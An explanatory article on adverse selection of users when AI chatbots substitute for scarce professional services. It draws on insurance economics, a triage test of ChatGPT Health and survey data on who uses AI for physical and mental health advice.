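# Adverse selection of users when AI assistance replaces scarce human services

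## What does it mean for an AI service to attract the users it serves worst?

Adverse selection of users occurs when the people more likely to use a service are those it serves worse than average. The term comes from the economics of insurance. It is a worry for chatbots and other AI systems that stand in for doctors, lawyers and tutors, because people who cannot get a professional's help have the most reason to use the AI system, and their problems may also be the ones it handles badly. A system could then do well in tests on ordinary users but worse among the people who depend on it.

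Zamani (2026), in *3 fixes for primary care access in the ChatGPT era*, describes a user of this kind. A woman in her 40s had chest tightness and persistent fatigue. Her previous doctor's office had no appointment for six weeks, so for three days she typed her symptoms into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and asked whether she should worry. She then walked into a clinic in the chain Zamani runs, carrying a printout of the conversation, and a clinician saw her within 20 minutes. Zamani blames the wait, not the chatbot. He does not give the diagnosis or say whether the chatbot's answers were right, so the story cannot show that it served her badly. But she turned to the chatbot because she could not get a timely appointment, and her symptoms were risky to bring to it. Zamani lists unusual presentations of heart attack in women among the things AI can miss.

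### The origin in insurance

Insurance textbooks used the phrase "adverse selection" before economic theorists did. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, quotes two of them and explains how it works. His main example is the used-car market, where only the seller knows whether a car is any good. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2. That car is worth only ¾p to a buyer, who therefore won't pay p. The same is true at any other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

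Akerlof then asks why people over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance, when insurers could have charged them more. He answers that applicants know more about their own health than the insurer does. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out and those who remain are increasingly sure that they will need the cover, so the average applicant is less healthy. In the extreme case, insurers can sell no policies at any price.

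Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modelled competition between insurers whose customers differ only in their probability of an accident, which each customer knows and the insurer does not. Accident-prone customers want more insurance. If one insurer sells everyone the same policy at a break-even price, a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price, attract the safer customers and leave the first insurer with a loss. If the market reaches an equilibrium, which it may not, high-risk customers buy full cover and low-risk customers settle for partial cover that is too limited to attract high-risk customers.

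Much of this mechanism doesn't apply to a free chatbot, which has no premium that could rise and no menu of policies to sort people by. But the people who choose a service are still not a random sample of the population, and their reasons for choosing it can be correlated with how hard they are to serve.

The analogy with insurance is also imperfect in two ways. An insurer pays for its bad risks and so notices them, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer mostly harms the person who asked, and the developer may never hear of it. The insurance buyer in these models also acts on knowledge of her own risk, but the six-week wait was enough reason for the woman with chest tightness to use a chatbot, even if she knew nothing about how well chatbots handle cases like hers.

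### Advantageous selection

The opposite pattern, advantageous selection, occurs when the people more likely to use a service are those it serves better than average or, for an insurer, those who cost less than average to cover. *Sources of Advantageous Selection* (Fang, Keane and Silverman, 2008) found it in the market for "Medigap", private insurance that covers gaps in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. During a six-month enrolment window, insurers may not turn applicants away or charge them more for existing illnesses, so sick people would be expected to buy it more often. Yet people with Medigap spent about $4,000 less on medical care, on average, than people without it. This was because they were healthier to begin with; among people in similar health, those with Medigap spent about $2,000 more.

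Earlier researchers had suspected that cautious people both buy insurance and look after themselves. Fang and colleagues found little sign of that here. Cognitive ability mattered much more, as older people with more of it were both healthier and more likely to buy a policy. Any trait that makes people both more likely to use a service and easier to serve well will produce advantageous selection. People who read well and know how to put a question, for example, may use a chatbot more and also get better answers from it.

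*Insurance Purchases of Older Americans* (Arapakis, French and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same market, linked survey answers to administrative spending records. In its preliminary results, Medigap buyers spent about $2,300 a year more than non-buyers, although the buyers were again in better health. Arapakis and colleagues think the most likely explanation is moral hazard, meaning that people with cover use more care because each extra visit costs them so little. An analyst who looked only at spending could easily have concluded that sicker people were buying the insurance. Comparing the users of an AI system with non-users carries the same risk, because the comparison mixes up what kind of people the users are with how the system has affected them.

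### Three meanings of "served worst"

The simplest measure of bad service is the error rate, the share of cases in which a person ends up with a wrong answer or decision. But the people with the highest error rate may not be the ones most harmed by errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 test in which OpenAI's consumer health tool was given written patient cases. The tool had to pick one of four levels of urgency for each case, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately, and physicians had settled the right level beforehand. The tool recommended medical care in 64.8% of responses when staying at home was correct, and it recommended less urgent care in 51.6% of responses when the emergency department was correct. The error rate was therefore higher for minor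 complaints, but few would call the people with those complaints the worst served, since an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed emergency.

The emergency figure is fragile, though, because it rests on two scenarios with 32 responses each. The tool underrated the urgency of an asthma attack 28 times and of a dangerous complication of diabetes 5 times. It made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke. The prompt also required a single-letter answer even where the tool would normally have asked a question first, and most people don't use a chatbot that way. The test covered only one version of the product, which OpenAI can update at any time.

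Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institution, reports that in the asthma case the tool's explanation included early warning signs of respiratory failure, but it advised waiting. In the responses Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce that underrated the urgency of the asthma, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A patient with a regular doctor might ring the practice that afternoon and be told to go to hospital. A patient who has to wait six weeks for an appointment has nobody to correct the advice and may be unable to follow it.

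Harm can therefore differ between two people even when the error rate is the same. In some versions of each case, the patient mentioned a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport. Among the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, the tool underrated the urgency of 14.3% of those with a barrier and 17.0% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similar error rates don't show which patients are better able to cope with an error.

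Another measure is net benefit, which is how much better or worse off a person is with the AI system than with their human alternative, meaning the professional help, if any, they would have without the system. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, argues for this measure in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results*. She says a chatbot should be compared with the care people would actually get without it, which may be none.

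Which users an AI system serves worst can depend on whether we measure its error rate or its net benefit. Suppose that the system leads 10% of people with a doctor to a wrong decision, and 30% of people without one. Without the system, people with a doctor would go wrong 5% of the time, and people without a doctor, who can only guess, would go wrong 50% of the time. The system therefore reduces wrong decisions by 20 per hundred among people without a doctor and increases them by 5 per hundred among people with one. If all the errors are equally serious, people without a doctor benefit most from the system, even though its error rate is three times as high for them.

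Adams concludes that a chatbot is "better than nothing", which is probably right for many people, but this is an empirical claim and can be wrong. People who can't get an appointment may still have other options. The woman in Zamani's account had a walk-in clinic within reach, and she eventually went there. If three days of conversation with a chatbot delay such a visit, and the illness is serious, the person would have done better without the chatbot. A claim of adverse selection can therefore hold on one measure and fail on another, so it is hard to assess without knowing which measure is meant.

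### Using AI instead of a professional, or as well as one

Judith Miller, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin whom Scientific American interviewed, asked the AI model Claude to explain the results of a scan and then took its analysis to her follow-up appointment. Because she used the chatbot in addition to seeing a doctor, her doctor had a chance to notice if it had misread the scan. Such corrections take time, and Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, complains of spending 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice. But people without a doctor don't have this safeguard.

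According to the same article, chatbots are probably replacing clinical advice altogether for uninsured people and people facing long waits. Surveys give this some support. Lower-income and younger adults are more likely to cite cost or trouble getting care as a reason for asking AI, according to PBS. Adverse selection would do the most damage when people use AI as a substitute, because the system's errors then directly affect their decisions.

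However, access to a professional protects people only if they consider the professional's judgment before acting. Scientific American also mentions a 75-year-old man in Seattle who died of a treatable leukemia after he reportedly refused treatment because of AI-generated evidence that he had a rare complication.

### How scarce the human services are

Bebinger (2026) reports in *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* that roughly 17% of American adults have no primary care physician. One of them, Tammy MacDonald of Westwood, Massachusetts, called 10 practices near her home after her doctor died, and none was taking new patients. Zamani cites a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that the shortfall of primary care physicians could reach 40,400 by 2036.

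Cost is often the obstacle to getting civil legal help. In the United States, a criminal defendant who faces prison and cannot afford a lawyer has a right to one at public expense. Tenants facing eviction and borrowers sued over a debt generally have no such right, so they must pay for a lawyer, get help from a charity or go without.

Intensive tutoring is effective but expensive. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that many programs cost several thousand dollars per student per year, and that districts trying to expand tutoring repeatedly have trouble staffing it. The AI tutoring program they studied cost about $15 per student per year.

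Scarcity creates demand for a substitute and can also change who uses it, because overstretched services choose their clients. In 2023/24, 46% of the children referred to mental health services received help, according to NHS data cited in the Youth Endowment Fund's *Young people shouldn't have to offend to access mental health support*. Professionals told the charity's researchers that services suit straightforward problems such as anxiety or low mood, and often exclude young people with several overlapping difficulties as too complex or too risky. These interviews were about children at risk of violence and do not measure how often services exclude patients overall. Akerlof noticed something similar in insurance, where employers' group policies went to people healthy enough to work, so cover was "least available to those who need it most". If professionals take the simple cases, the people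 who turn to an AI system instead will tend to have more complex problems.

### Measuring use and benefit

Studies of AI services often use four terms from the evaluation of public programs. Take-up is the share of people with access to a service who use it. A pilot is a limited trial of a system before wide release. The target population is the people who will use the system once it is widely available. An intention-to-treat estimate is the average effect of being offered a service, including people who never use it.

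The tutoring study illustrates all four. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, randomly choosing which grades would practise mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Take-up looks high or low depending on what counts as use. While 96% of students messaged the tutor at least once, the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised. In the second year, assignment to the program raised scores by about 0.08 standard deviations (a common unit for the spread of test scores). This intention-to-treat estimate includes students who left the remedial sessions partway through. The implied effect for a student who took part all year was 0.14 standard deviations.

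Because assignment was random, the estimate of 0.08 avoids the problem that affected the Medigap comparisons. But it is an average over the students in that trial, who practised in compulsory sessions with a teacher in the room. Students who seek out an AI tutor at home are a different population, and we cannot tell from the trial alone who they would be or how much the tutor would help them.

The claim that an AI service attracts the users it serves worst has two parts. People with some characteristic must be more likely than others to use the service, and the service must work less well for people with that characteristic. Either part can be true without the other. People without a doctor might be more likely to use a chatbot but get answers as good as anyone else's. A chatbot might give worse answers to people who write in a second language, but those people might rarely use it. Surveys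 of use provide evidence about the first part and accuracy tests provide evidence about the second, but adverse selection requires both to hold for the same people.

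## When would the people served worst be the likeliest users?

A person deciding whether to put a problem to an AI system weighs it against whatever else they could do. Suppose that solving the problem is worth V to them. They think the AI system would solve it with probability q and their human alternative would solve it with probability h. Using the AI system takes effort worth c, and the human alternative costs k in money and waiting. They use the AI system if

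qV − c > hV − k

or, rearranged, if (q − h)V + k > c. For someone with no professional to turn to, h is the chance of sorting the problem out alone and k is close to zero.

A more severe problem raises V. Losing access to a professional lowers h, and a long wait or a high fee raises k. Skill with the tool raises q and lowers c. If people misjudge the tool's quality, q differs from its real chance of success. All of these change who uses the tool.

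### Severity and the lack of an alternative

Severity alone can make people more or less likely to rely on a chatbot, because it multiplies the difference between q and h. As the problem gets worse, a person who trusts their doctor more than the chatbot becomes less likely to rely on the chatbot, while a person whose only alternative is guessing becomes more likely to.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, modelled this choice for legal claims. Each person can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or drop the claim, and AI reduces the effort of drafting documents. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 50% of the time and spend $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. People then drop claims worth less than $4,000, hire a lawyer for claims above $10,000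 and represent themselves in between. If AI halves the drafting effort, people represent themselves for claims between $2,000 and about $13,300. Some of these new users would otherwise have dropped their claims, and others would have hired a lawyer.

That upper limit applies only to people who can pay the lawyer. Someone who cannot raise $5,000 will represent themselves in any claim above $2,000, including those where losing would hurt most. So the people who bring the most serious problems to the AI system are mainly those who have no professional to help them.

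Zhang and colleagues give everyone the same chance of winning alone, so their model can produce adverse selection only if people without a professional also have problems that are harder for the AI system. This is plausible where overstretched services turn away complicated cases. Professionals told the Youth Endowment Fund that children's mental health services do this. But a serious problem isn't always a hard one. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health never underrated the urgency of textbook emergencies such as stroke.

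### Skill, effort and screening by burden

Skill usually works in the opposite direction. People who can describe a problem clearly and spot a doubtful answer get more out of the tool, so they have more reason to use it, and their error rate is lower. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, a randomised trial of short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions, provides some evidence of this. Participants with limited health literacy were less inclined to use ChatGPT for lower-risk questions. The researchers found no such difference for higher-risk questions, so skill may have the least effect on who uses the tool when errors matter most. These were stated intentions, though, and people may act differently when they are ill.

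People who apply for public benefits often have to wait, travel or fill in forms. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, called such burdens "ordeals" and argued that they can screen out people who need the benefit less. Suppose a government cannot tell which of two people needs a benefit more. One would gain 100 units of wellbeing from it and the other 10. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the needier one will apply. The screening works better still if the burden is lighter for those who gain more. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of covering medical bills only for patients in hospital, which is a light burden for very sick people because most of them would rather be there anyway. They concede that any such rule will also deny benefits to some of the people it is meant for.

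If a burden such as creating an account falls equally on everyone, this reasoning implies that the people who still use an AI system will be those with the most to gain. They may also be the hardest to serve. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found this combination in a Massachusetts program that gave free health insurance to people on very low incomes. Until 2010, the program picked a plan for approved applicants who failed to choose one. When it stopped, enrolment fell by 33%, although choosing took only a phone call, a letter or a visit to a website. The people who no longer enrolled were younger and healthier, and Shepard and Wagner calculate that losing them made the average enrollee 15% more expensive to cover. Illness made the insurance both more valuable to enrollees and more expensive to provide. Similarly, a complicated problem can make an AI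 system both more attractive to use and more likely to make mistakes.

But burdens often fall unequally. In a simple model of disability benefit claims, Deshpande and Li show that a new burden deters each group in proportion to how heavily it falls on that group. Lost working time deters people who could earn well, while complicated paperwork can mostly deter people who are less able to work and need the benefit more. Their paper *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) found the pattern expected from paperwork. When the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. If the closures did not change the chances of those who still applied, the people deterred would have qualified 1.6 times as often as the average applicant. The effects were largest for people with little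 education and those with moderately severe conditions.

Using a chatbot well takes effort that is more like paperwork than waiting, because the user has to put symptoms or a dispute into words, choose which details matter and judge the reply. This probably discourages many of the people who would get the worst answers, which makes selection more advantageous. But it leaves those people worse off if their human alternative is worse than a mediocre answer.

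A chatbot also lets people avoid the burdens of the human service. Zeckhauser (2020) writes in *Strategic sorting* that waiting is the most common ordeal in health care, and that the patients most willing to bear it are those who benefit most from treatment. If so, the patients who leave the queue for a chatbot would mostly have minor complaints, which would again make selection advantageous. The argument is weaker for urgent illness. A six-week wait is a nuisance for someone with a stable rash but could be dangerous for the woman with chest tightness, so the sicker patient has the stronger reason to look elsewhere.

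### Mistaken beliefs about quality

The choice depends on what people believe about the tool, and mistaken beliefs can lead them to ask it the questions it handles badly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that this can make a more capable model perform worse in use. They imagine one model that can answer only arithmetic questions, and another that can answer arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and so get no wrong answers from it. The same user may see the second model handle multivariable calculus and trust it with all of mathematics. If a quarter of their questions are about single-variable calculus, a quarter of the answers will be wrong.

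Vafa and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 judgments from people who had seen a language model answer one question and had to predict how it would do on another. They used these to estimate which questions people would give to various models. When the stakes were high, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose for them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. Those models are now old, but the same problem arises with stronger models whenever success on one question misleads people about another.

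A person can also be drawn to AI without overrating it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable than better-informed people did. Undergraduates who knew less about AI, for example, were keener to use it for their assignments. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic when a machine does something that seems to need human qualities, such as humour or empathy. The pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to need those qualities. If people who know little about AI also get worse answers from it, their enthusiasm would produce adverse selection and counteract the effect of skill. The direction of selection may therefore differ between services, since a chatbot offering emotional support seems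 more likely to attract people who know little about AI than one that calculates a tax bill.

Beliefs affect net benefit too, because without AI a person may recognise that they don't know the answer and ask someone else. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped participants from withholding judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. Paying participants for accuracy made them consult the AI less and override it more, but only partly corrected the problem. People with serious problems may therefore be more careful with a chatbot than casual users are, but still not careful enough.

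### How selection changes the error rate

The combined effect of all these influences on the error rate follows from one identity. Let e be a person's chance of ending up with a wrong answer if they use the tool, and p their probability of using it. Everyone has an e, including people who never use the tool. Write E[ ] for an average over the whole population. Each person counts among the users in proportion to p, so the error rate among users is E[ep]/E[p]. The covariance of e and p, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is E[ep] − E[e]E[p]. Subtracting the population error rate, E[e], from the users' error rate therefore gives

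error rate among users − error rate in the population = Cov(e, p) / E[p].

Statisticians know this result from surveys in which people choose whether to respond. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, states it in terms of each person's probability of taking part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces that probability with a record of who took part, which makes the result an exact identity for any data set, however people were selected.

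A positive covariance means adverse selection and a negative one means advantageous selection. The gap disappears when everyone uses the tool, and it can be large when few people do. Bethlehem calculates that if 70% of people respond to a survey, selection can move its average by at most 0.65 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey with about 170,000 respondents, or 1.3% of adults, the limit was 8.61 standard deviations. Likewise, the error rate among a chatbot's users can be far from the population's, even if the chatbot has millions of users.

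With only two groups, the covariance between take-up and error rates is the product of the two groups' population shares, the difference in their take-up and the difference in their error rates. If either difference is zero, there is no selection on errors.

Suppose 80% of people have simple needs, use the tool at a rate of 25%, and meet errors 4% of the time. The other 20% have complex needs and no professional, use the tool at a rate of 50%, and meet errors 20% of the time. The population error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. A pilot that enrolled the two groups in proportion to their numbers would measure the same rate. Average take-up is 30%. The covariance between take-up and error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.0064, and dividing it by the average take-up of 0.3 gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The error rate among users is therefore 9.3%.

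This is adverse selection, but whether the tool does harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose that without it, people with simple needs, who can see a professional, would have a bad outcome 2% of the time, and people with complex needs would have one 50% of the time.

| Per 1,000 people | Simple needs | Complex needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Users of the tool | 200 | 100 | 300 |
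| Users who go wrong with the tool | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Same users who would go wrong without it | 4 | 50 | 54 |

Per 1,000 people, the tool causes 4 extra errors among those with simple needs and prevents 30 among those with complex needs, a net reduction of 26. The identity also holds for net benefit if e is replaced by each person's reduction in errors. The tool would reduce errors by an average of 4.4 percentage points if everyone used it, but it reduces them by 8.7 points among its actual users, so selection is advantageous on net benefit even though it is adverse on errors.

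Judging the tool by its users' error rate could then be seriously misleading. If half of the people with simple needs and a quarter of those with complex needs used the tool, reversing the two groups' rates of use, the error rate among users would fall to 5.8%. The tool would look much safer, but it would prevent only 7 errors per 1,000 people.

The benefit in this example depends heavily on assuming that people with complex needs would go wrong half the time without AI. If they would go wrong only 24% of the time, because a helpline or a knowledgeable relative could catch most mistakes, the benefit would vanish. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but a confident wrong answer that stops someone from seeking help may do more damage than a wrong guess they know is a guess.

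### Where the insurance analogy fails

A chatbot that is free, or has the same monthly fee for everyone, has no equivalent of the premium spiral that Akerlof described. Errors among users with complex needs do not raise the price for users with simple needs, so those with simple needs have no reason to leave. In the example, the error rate among users could stay at 9.3% indefinitely.

The price of the human service may rise, though. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an expensive law firm does some work that clients would readily send elsewhere. As AI improves cheaper rivals, clients move that work to them, and the firm can profitably charge more for the rest. The largest US law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 with almost no increase in billable hours, which fits the model, although much of the movement of work between firms began before generative AI. These firms serve corporate clients,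 and it is uncertain whether family lawyers or private tutors would also raise their fees. If they did, fewer people could afford them.

The developer can also change who uses the tool by restricting it. A developer worried about lawsuits or bad publicity might make its system decline complex medical or legal questions, much as an insurer might refuse a customer who is likely to be expensive. In the example, this would cut the error rate among users from 9.3% to 4%. But the 100 users with complex needs would again go wrong half the time. The tool would now serve only people with a better alternative, so it would cause 4 errors per 1,000 people instead of preventing 26.

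Funders may respond to the tool by cutting the human service. Suppose they withdraw professionals from 200 of the 800 people with simple needs, who would now go wrong 10% of the time on their own. Half of these 200 people use the tool, with the same 4% error rate as before. The error rate among users falls to 8.6% because a larger share of them now have simple needs. The tool also appears more beneficial, preventing 33 errors per 1,000 people compared with having no tool, because the alternative has become worse. Yet total errors among users and non-users rise from 90 to 99 per 1,000 people.

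## Who turns to AI for health and mental health advice?

The worked example above assumed that people with complex needs and no professional use an AI system twice as often as everyone else. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found a difference of about that size between uninsured and insured adults in the United States who sought mental health advice. In its nationally representative survey of 1,343 adults, conducted between 24 February and 2 March 2026, 30% of uninsured people had asked an AI tool about their mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured people. Use for physical health did not differ by insurance.

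A combined figure doesn't show this contrast. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, an article based on the same poll, puts use for either purpose at 40% among uninsured people and 31% among insured people. Those figures alone could wrongly suggest that uninsured people turn to AI somewhat more often for every kind of health problem.

### Physical health

In the KFF poll, 29% of adults had asked AI about their physical health in the past year. In a later poll, published in June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

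People with more money and education use chatbots for health more than others do. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, carried out in June 2026 and published that August. Overall, 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight listed health reasons, such as working out the cause of symptoms or understanding lab results. The share was 48% among upper-income adults and 28% among lower-income adults. It was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with no education beyond high school. Age also works against selection by need, because older people are ill more often but use chatbots for health less. The share was 17% among adults aged 65 or over and 44% among those under 30.

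Kikuchi and colleagues note that the same groups are the main users of chatbots in general. Doctors' fees give poorer people an extra reason to ask a chatbot instead, but they are less likely to use chatbots at all, and this seems to have a larger effect. Use also varies with attitudes to AI. Among people more excited than concerned about the spread of AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited.

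KFF found that insurance made no difference to physical health use. Uninsured adults are younger on average, and 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, so age alone should have made uninsured people heavier users. Their lower incomes may have offset this. The uninsured group was also small. If one respondent in ten lacked insurance, the group had about 130 people, and its percentages could be off by about 10 points in either direction. KFF could therefore have missed a modest difference, though probably not a twofold one.

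### Cost and access as reasons

Of people who had used AI for their physical or mental health, 65% told KFF that wanting fast advice was a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. Fewer cited cost or access, but these reasons were much more common among younger and poorer users.

| Major reason for using AI (KFF) | All users | Under 30 | 50 and over | Household income under $40,000 |
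|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% | 38% | 6% | about 25% |

Younger adults are also more likely to have low incomes and no insurance, so some users are counted in both the young and low-income columns.

A second survey found a larger difference by income. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), an April announcement from a non-profit group that works on health care costs, reports on a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from October to December 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% said they did so partly because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. The share was 32% among people earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% among those earning $180,000 or more.

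None of this shows that people who struggle to pay are more likely to use AI. If a third of poor users cite cost, that may only be because a third of all poor people have trouble paying for a doctor. To measure selection, we need to compare the share of each group that uses AI, and that share is lower among poorer people.

A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. In the Pew survey, 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health. If 32% of them do so because they cannot pay for a doctor, as in the Gallup survey, then about 9% of all lower-income adults use a chatbot for that reason. The same calculation for upper-income adults, of whom 48% use chatbots for health and 2% of those users cannot pay for a doctor, gives about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two surveys divide people by income differently and ask about different periods. But they suggest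 that people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor are mostly poor, even though chatbot health users as a whole are better off than average. A developer who looked only at the average user would therefore learn little about the people who can't afford a doctor.

### Use alongside doctors

Most people who ask AI about their health also see a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users said they liked to do their own research before an appointment, and 56% said they did so afterwards. Many of their questions were about everyday matters such as nutrition and exercise. West Health reports that 84% still saw a provider, while 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. It estimates that this 14% represents about 14 million adults. That seems too high, since it also estimates that about 66 million Americans have used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9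 million.

The 14% figure also leaves out the people of most concern here. Someone who has no doctor, or cannot pay for one, has no visit to skip, so they would not count as having replaced a doctor with AI even if AI was their only source of advice.

In a KFF poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they later consulted a doctor or other provider. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, so only about 42% of the young users followed up. Some of those who didn't will have had a minor complaint that needed no doctor, and others will have had no doctor to go to. The poll does not separate these cases, so a low rate of follow-up is weak evidence of harm.

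### What company records can show

Developers can observe use directly, without relying on people's memories. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health care every day. In the United States, about 7 in 10 health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. Over four weeks in late 2025, the company counted an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. It presents these figures as signs that ChatGPT is helping to close gaps in access to care.

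The share of messages sent outside clinic hours is hard to interpret without knowing when people send messages about other subjects. Someone who sent messages evenly between 7am and 11pm would send 44% of them outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, or 60% if clinics close at weekends. The actual figure is higher, but people may use ChatGPT more in the evening because they are not at work. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, cites a separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which discussions of personal symptoms and conditions became more frequent in the evening and at night. This could reflect a shortage of care after hours, or people worrying about their health when they have time to think about it.

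The count of health messages from hospital deserts also lacks a population baseline. Wyoming ranks first among the states at 4.15%, which appears to be the share of its health messages that came from hospital deserts. People in those places send more health messages per person than other users in the state only if they make up less than 4.15% of Wyoming's ChatGPT users, and OpenAI does not give that share. The ranking may therefore mainly show which states have the largest share of people living far from a hospital. Even the total of 580,000 messages a week is uncertain, because the report's state-by-state counts, which it labels as covering a month, add up to only about 555,000.

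Records of conversations also don't show whether a user has insurance or a doctor, or whose illness the question is about. OpenAI profiles a tax professional in San Francisco who asked ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision. Her mother was in Indonesia and went to hospital after the chatbot warned of a possible stroke. A count by user location would have placed this need for care in San Francisco. Company records are better for measuring what people ask about, including crises such as suicidal thoughts, and how often they come back. To show whether scarcity increases use, a company would have to publish rates of use per person for areas with and without nearby care, ideally for users of similar age and income.

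Barnhart argues that people without access to care will turn to the most available alternative. The surveys do not support this for physical health as a whole. Many people do use a chatbot because they cannot get or afford a doctor, but overall use is higher among richer and better-educated people, and no higher among uninsured people than insured people. The surveys do not rule out adverse selection among people with urgent or complicated illnesses, because none of them breaks down use by how ill people were.

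### Mental health

The difference by insurance is much stronger evidence of selection than the reasons people give, because it compares AI use between groups. But insurance may not be the cause. KFF points out that younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, and both groups are more likely to use AI for mental health. Among adults under 30, 28% used it this way, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 or over. So did 21% of Black adults, 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults.

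Age probably explains only part of the difference. Suppose that 30% of uninsured adults were under 30, 45% were aged 30 to 49 and 25% were older. If they used AI at the average rate for their age, 18.5% of them would have asked it about their mental health, not 30%. Even if every uninsured adult were under 30, the expected share would be only 28%. Age and ethnicity together might explain more. The uninsured group was also small, so the true difference could be considerably smaller or larger than 16 points. Uninsured people may also be in greater distress, which would give them more reason to seek help of any kind.

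Two surveys compared people by the severity of their problems. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales and found that 25% had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The share was 38% among victims of serious violence and 44% among those who had committed it, compared with 23% among those with no experience of it. The teenagers involved in violence had far more serious problems. More than half had harmed themselves or thought about ending their lives in the past year, compared with 12% of those with no experience of violence.

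The other survey measured distress directly. In November 2025, psychologists at Tel-Hai, a university in northern Israel, questioned 584 Israeli adults who had used generative AI at least once in the past year. They published the results a year later in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third had used AI for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. The exact figures were 29.3% and 47%, according to *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), a Russian-language account of the study. Distress was more closely related to this use than was anything else the psychologists measured. However, they counted a single conversation as use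 and did not assess whether the conversations helped.

### Other explanations for the link with distress

Youth does not seem to explain why distressed people use AI, although young people use chatbots more and often have poor mental health. The Youth Endowment Fund found large differences even though it compared teenagers within a five-year age range. Ueda (2026) tested this more directly in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, asking 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 how often they used AI to deal with mental health concerns in a typical week. After adjusting for age, income, education, ethnicity and several other characteristics, she found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of weekly use. People in their thirties were also more likely to be users than people in their twenties.

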